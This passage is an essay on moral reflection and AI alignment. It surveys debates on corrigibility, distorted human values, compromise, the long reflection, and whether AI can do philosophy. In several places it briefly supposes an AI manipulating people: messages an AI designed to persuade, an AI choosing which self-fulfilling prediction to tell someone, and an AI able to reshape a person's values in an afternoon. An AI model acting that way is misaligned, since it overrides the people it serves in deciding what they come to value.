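The question came from Christiano's argument that an AI that wants to let people correct it doesn't need to understand their preferences perfectly, because it knows they would want its understanding to improve. Dai replied that the person and the AI together may still start with a distorted version of the person's true values. Unless those distorted values also correct themselves, an AI that is easy to correct will help the person pursue the wrong goals.

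Dai listed three kinds of distortion. People may hold a mistaken moral view, for example by giving too much weight to a current ideology. They may have bad attitudes to changing their minds, such as punishing disagreement or preferring advisers who flatter them. Or they may be innocently careless about new dangers, such as exotic experiences or messages an AI has designed to persuade them.

The second kind seems the most serious because it affects whether people can fix the others. Suppose two people start 10 units away from the best values. One welcomes criticism and reduces their error by a tenth in each round of reflection, while the other listens only to admirers and increases theirs by a tenth. After 50 rounds, the first person is about 0.05 units away and the second is about 1,170.

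One commenter therefore guessed that the basin is very wide in some directions and very narrow in others. He thought people were less likely to be wrong about broad principles of learning than about particular values, and that good enough principles would eventually lead people to find the mistakes in them. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. He generously estimated that three people were working full-time on how AI should handle philosophical reasoning or people's attitudes to changing their own values.

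Another commenter suspected that there were several basins. People and AI might influence each other through a series of steps that each seemed reasonable at the time, and end up somewhere we would find appalling. He imagined a future in which everyone has electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains and nobody objects. He proposed testing such outcomes by asking whether the people could still survive as hunter-gatherers and rebuild civilisation. The society with electrodes would fail this test, but a cruel society could pass it if its members were hardy enough.

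### Convergence or compromise

People may not need to agree if they can share the future. In essays published in 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of Forethought, doubted that a very good future would come easily even if humanity avoided disaster, because many things have to go right and getting one wrong could lose most of the potential value. If the value of a future were the product of ten factors, such as how people treat digital minds and how they use distant space, a society that scored 80% on each would get about 11% of the possible total.

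MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it unlikely that most people would converge on the right moral view and also be motivated to act on it. They were more hopeful about trade between people with different aims. Someone who wants a beautiful Earth and someone who wants happy minds in distant galaxies can both get nearly everything they want. Trade works badly if some groups threaten to create what others hate most, and Althaus's fanatics would do the most damage this way. Trade also requires power to be spread widely enough that people with good values have something to offer.

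Selfish people might have little use for distant galaxies, and if so, altruists could buy those galaxies cheaply. A Forethought podcast about handing decisions to AI discussed whether people's selfish desires would be satisfied once advanced AI had made everyone rich. Carlsmith treats the idea that they would be as another convenient assumption that needs evidence.

Dale and Saad favour a form of compromise within the AI itself, called a moral parliament, in which representatives of competing moral views bargain with each other. Each view gets seats in proportion to how plausible it is, so a view weakened by an evolutionary argument could lose seats without losing all its influence. Someone still has to judge how plausible each view is in order to allocate the seats.

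In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse describes people who think a great future must remain recognisably human. A future run by AI successors might seem empty to them even if it involved a lot of moral reflection and contained nothing they found offensive. They could accept a compromise that kept part of the universe human, but they would have no reason to accept whatever conclusion reflection led to.

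### The long reflection

If people can't tell in advance where reflection leads, they could at least finish it before doing anything permanent. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "long reflection," in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take its time deciding what kind of future it wanted before reshaping the universe.

Adelstein argues for this in *For A Deep Reflection*. If people had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they might have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming. Plausible moral theories can also lead to opposite conclusions. Under some, adding any life worth living makes the world better, so a vast population of barely happy people could be a utopia. Under others, only lives above a higher threshold make the world better, and the same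 population would be a disaster.

Adelstein adds that if more reflection wouldn't improve big decisions, less probably would, since we are unlikely to be doing exactly the right amount. He overlooks the possibility that reflection helps up to a point and then makes little difference. One of his readers thought too much reflection was harmful, because mistakes build up when people reason for a long time without testing their ideas against the world. If each step of an argument has a 98% chance of being sound, a 50-step argument has only a 36% chance of being sound throughout. The reader wanted people to reflect while they expanded into space, and to learn from the results.

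A long reflection would also have to be extremely safe. MacAskill suggested in 2018 that it might take 10,000 years. To have a 90% chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep the annual risk of catastrophe below about 1 in 95,000.

Other critics doubt that people could reflect first and act later. In an article excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson argues that small local choices often add up within decades to changes that are too hard to reverse. He says that preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. According to *Long reflection*, an Effective Altruism Forum reference page, critics also argue that to become safe, humanity would have to make irreversible decisions about global government, space and human enhancement, which are the decisions the long reflection was supposed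 to postpone.

Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, makes a similar point about MacAskill's suggestion that the people reflecting might first enhance their intelligence. Doing so would already answer one of the main questions they would have to consider, which is whether to alter human nature. These objections seem right about a complete halt but are weaker against a partial one, in which people delay only the least reversible steps, such as settling other star systems.

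#### What AI can and cannot speed up

More recently, some writers have suggested that AI could complete the reflection in months or even weeks. Stefan Torges disputed this in November 2026 in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*. He distinguishes learning (forming more accurate beliefs) from becoming (changing what one values and how one decides). AI could speed up learning enormously. People could then defer to AIs that had repeatedly proved right, much as they already defer to experts.

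Torges thinks becoming is different because hearing the result doesn't change the person. Suppose an AI simulates a vengeful man's future and reports that a wiser version of him would give up revenge. The man still wants revenge after hearing this. Torges argues that becoming the wiser version takes experience and practice over something like a human lifetime.

He also considers whether an AI could help by predicting what the person will in fact choose. Hearing the prediction may affect the choice, which leaves three possibilities:

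- Only one prediction would still come true after the person heard it. It then either makes no difference or brings about its own truth.
- No prediction would still come true, perhaps because the person always defies them, so the AI can say nothing accurate.
- Several predictions would each come true if the person heard them. A man might become cynical if told he would, and generous if told that instead. By picking which one to tell him, the AI makes the choice for him.

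The AI has not sped up the person's own reflection in any of these cases. People could hand their decisions to an AI that acts on behalf of their future selves. But after thousands of years of reflection, those selves might want a world that seems alien to the people who have to live in it now.

Torges accepts that AI could speed things up more if there are objective moral facts. But people would still have to care about those facts, and might not if the facts seemed abhorrent at first.

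His distinction is sound, though his estimate of the time needed is less certain. Hitchens changed his mind about waterboarding as soon as he experienced it, and AI might provide other vivid experiences quickly and safely. But the faster such a method works, the harder it is to distinguish from manipulation, and an AI that can make a vengeful man forgiving in an afternoon could probably also do the reverse.

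### Why Dai wants metaphilosophy first

Dai describes philosophy as using methods nobody understands well to work on confusing questions. Metaphilosophy tries to understand those methods, including what makes philosophical reasoning good. In mathematics, people can check a proof even if they could never have found it. They have no comparable way to check an AI's conclusion about whether the creatures in the game matter, so they would have to judge the reasoning behind it. Dai fears that people don't understand good reasoning well enough to judge it or to teach it to an AI.

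One objection is that there may be no single right way to do philosophy, just as there may be no right preferences. A commenter replied that this would make work on metaphilosophy more urgent, because if the choice of method is partly up to people, they should make it before they delegate philosophy to AIs cleverer than they are. Another critic supported some research on metaphilosophy but feared that Dai had set an impossible standard, and that people would use the lack of a solution to justify policies with major downsides, such as pausing AI.

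Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks AI could become good at philosophy without such a theory, because people did. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and their philosophical ability was a by-product of general intelligence. He gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He accepts that better reasoning may only make a mind's beliefs more consistent, in which case an AI with bad starting points would stay wrong.

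Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan is one from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several very capable AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then put philosophical questions to the ones that did best. He acknowledges a weakness in the plan, which is that the best way to reason about physics may not be the best way to reason about ethics, so an AI could forecast elections perfectly and still be unable to tell whether retribution is good.

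There is very little evidence about how well today's AIs do philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog rates their answers above those of most undergraduates but below those of doctoral students and professional philosophers. That is one person's impression of the quality of the arguments, not of whether the conclusions are right. Professional philosophers disagree widely on the hardest questions, so an AI that matched them would presumably leave those questions open.

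In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai discussed whether the wisdom of leading AIs is bound to lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. Two essays in Forethought's newsletter give some reason to expect a lag. James Tillman reports that some recent models keep getting better results when they use far more computing power on a problem than they ever did in training. He expects this to work best where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics or hacking. Owen Cotton-Barratt expects theoretical alignment research to be harder to automate than experiments, because it lacks a clear signal of progress.

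Cotton-Barratt also suggests using models trained only on old texts to learn how to get AI to work out theoretical ideas that came later. Researchers could try this with ethics by training a model on writing from before the campaigns against slavery and asking it what was wrong with the society of the time. They would have to remove early objections to slavery from the training data, and success would show only that the model could reach conclusions we already accept. But the experiment would still test whether an AI can find a moral mistake that nearly everyone at the time missed.
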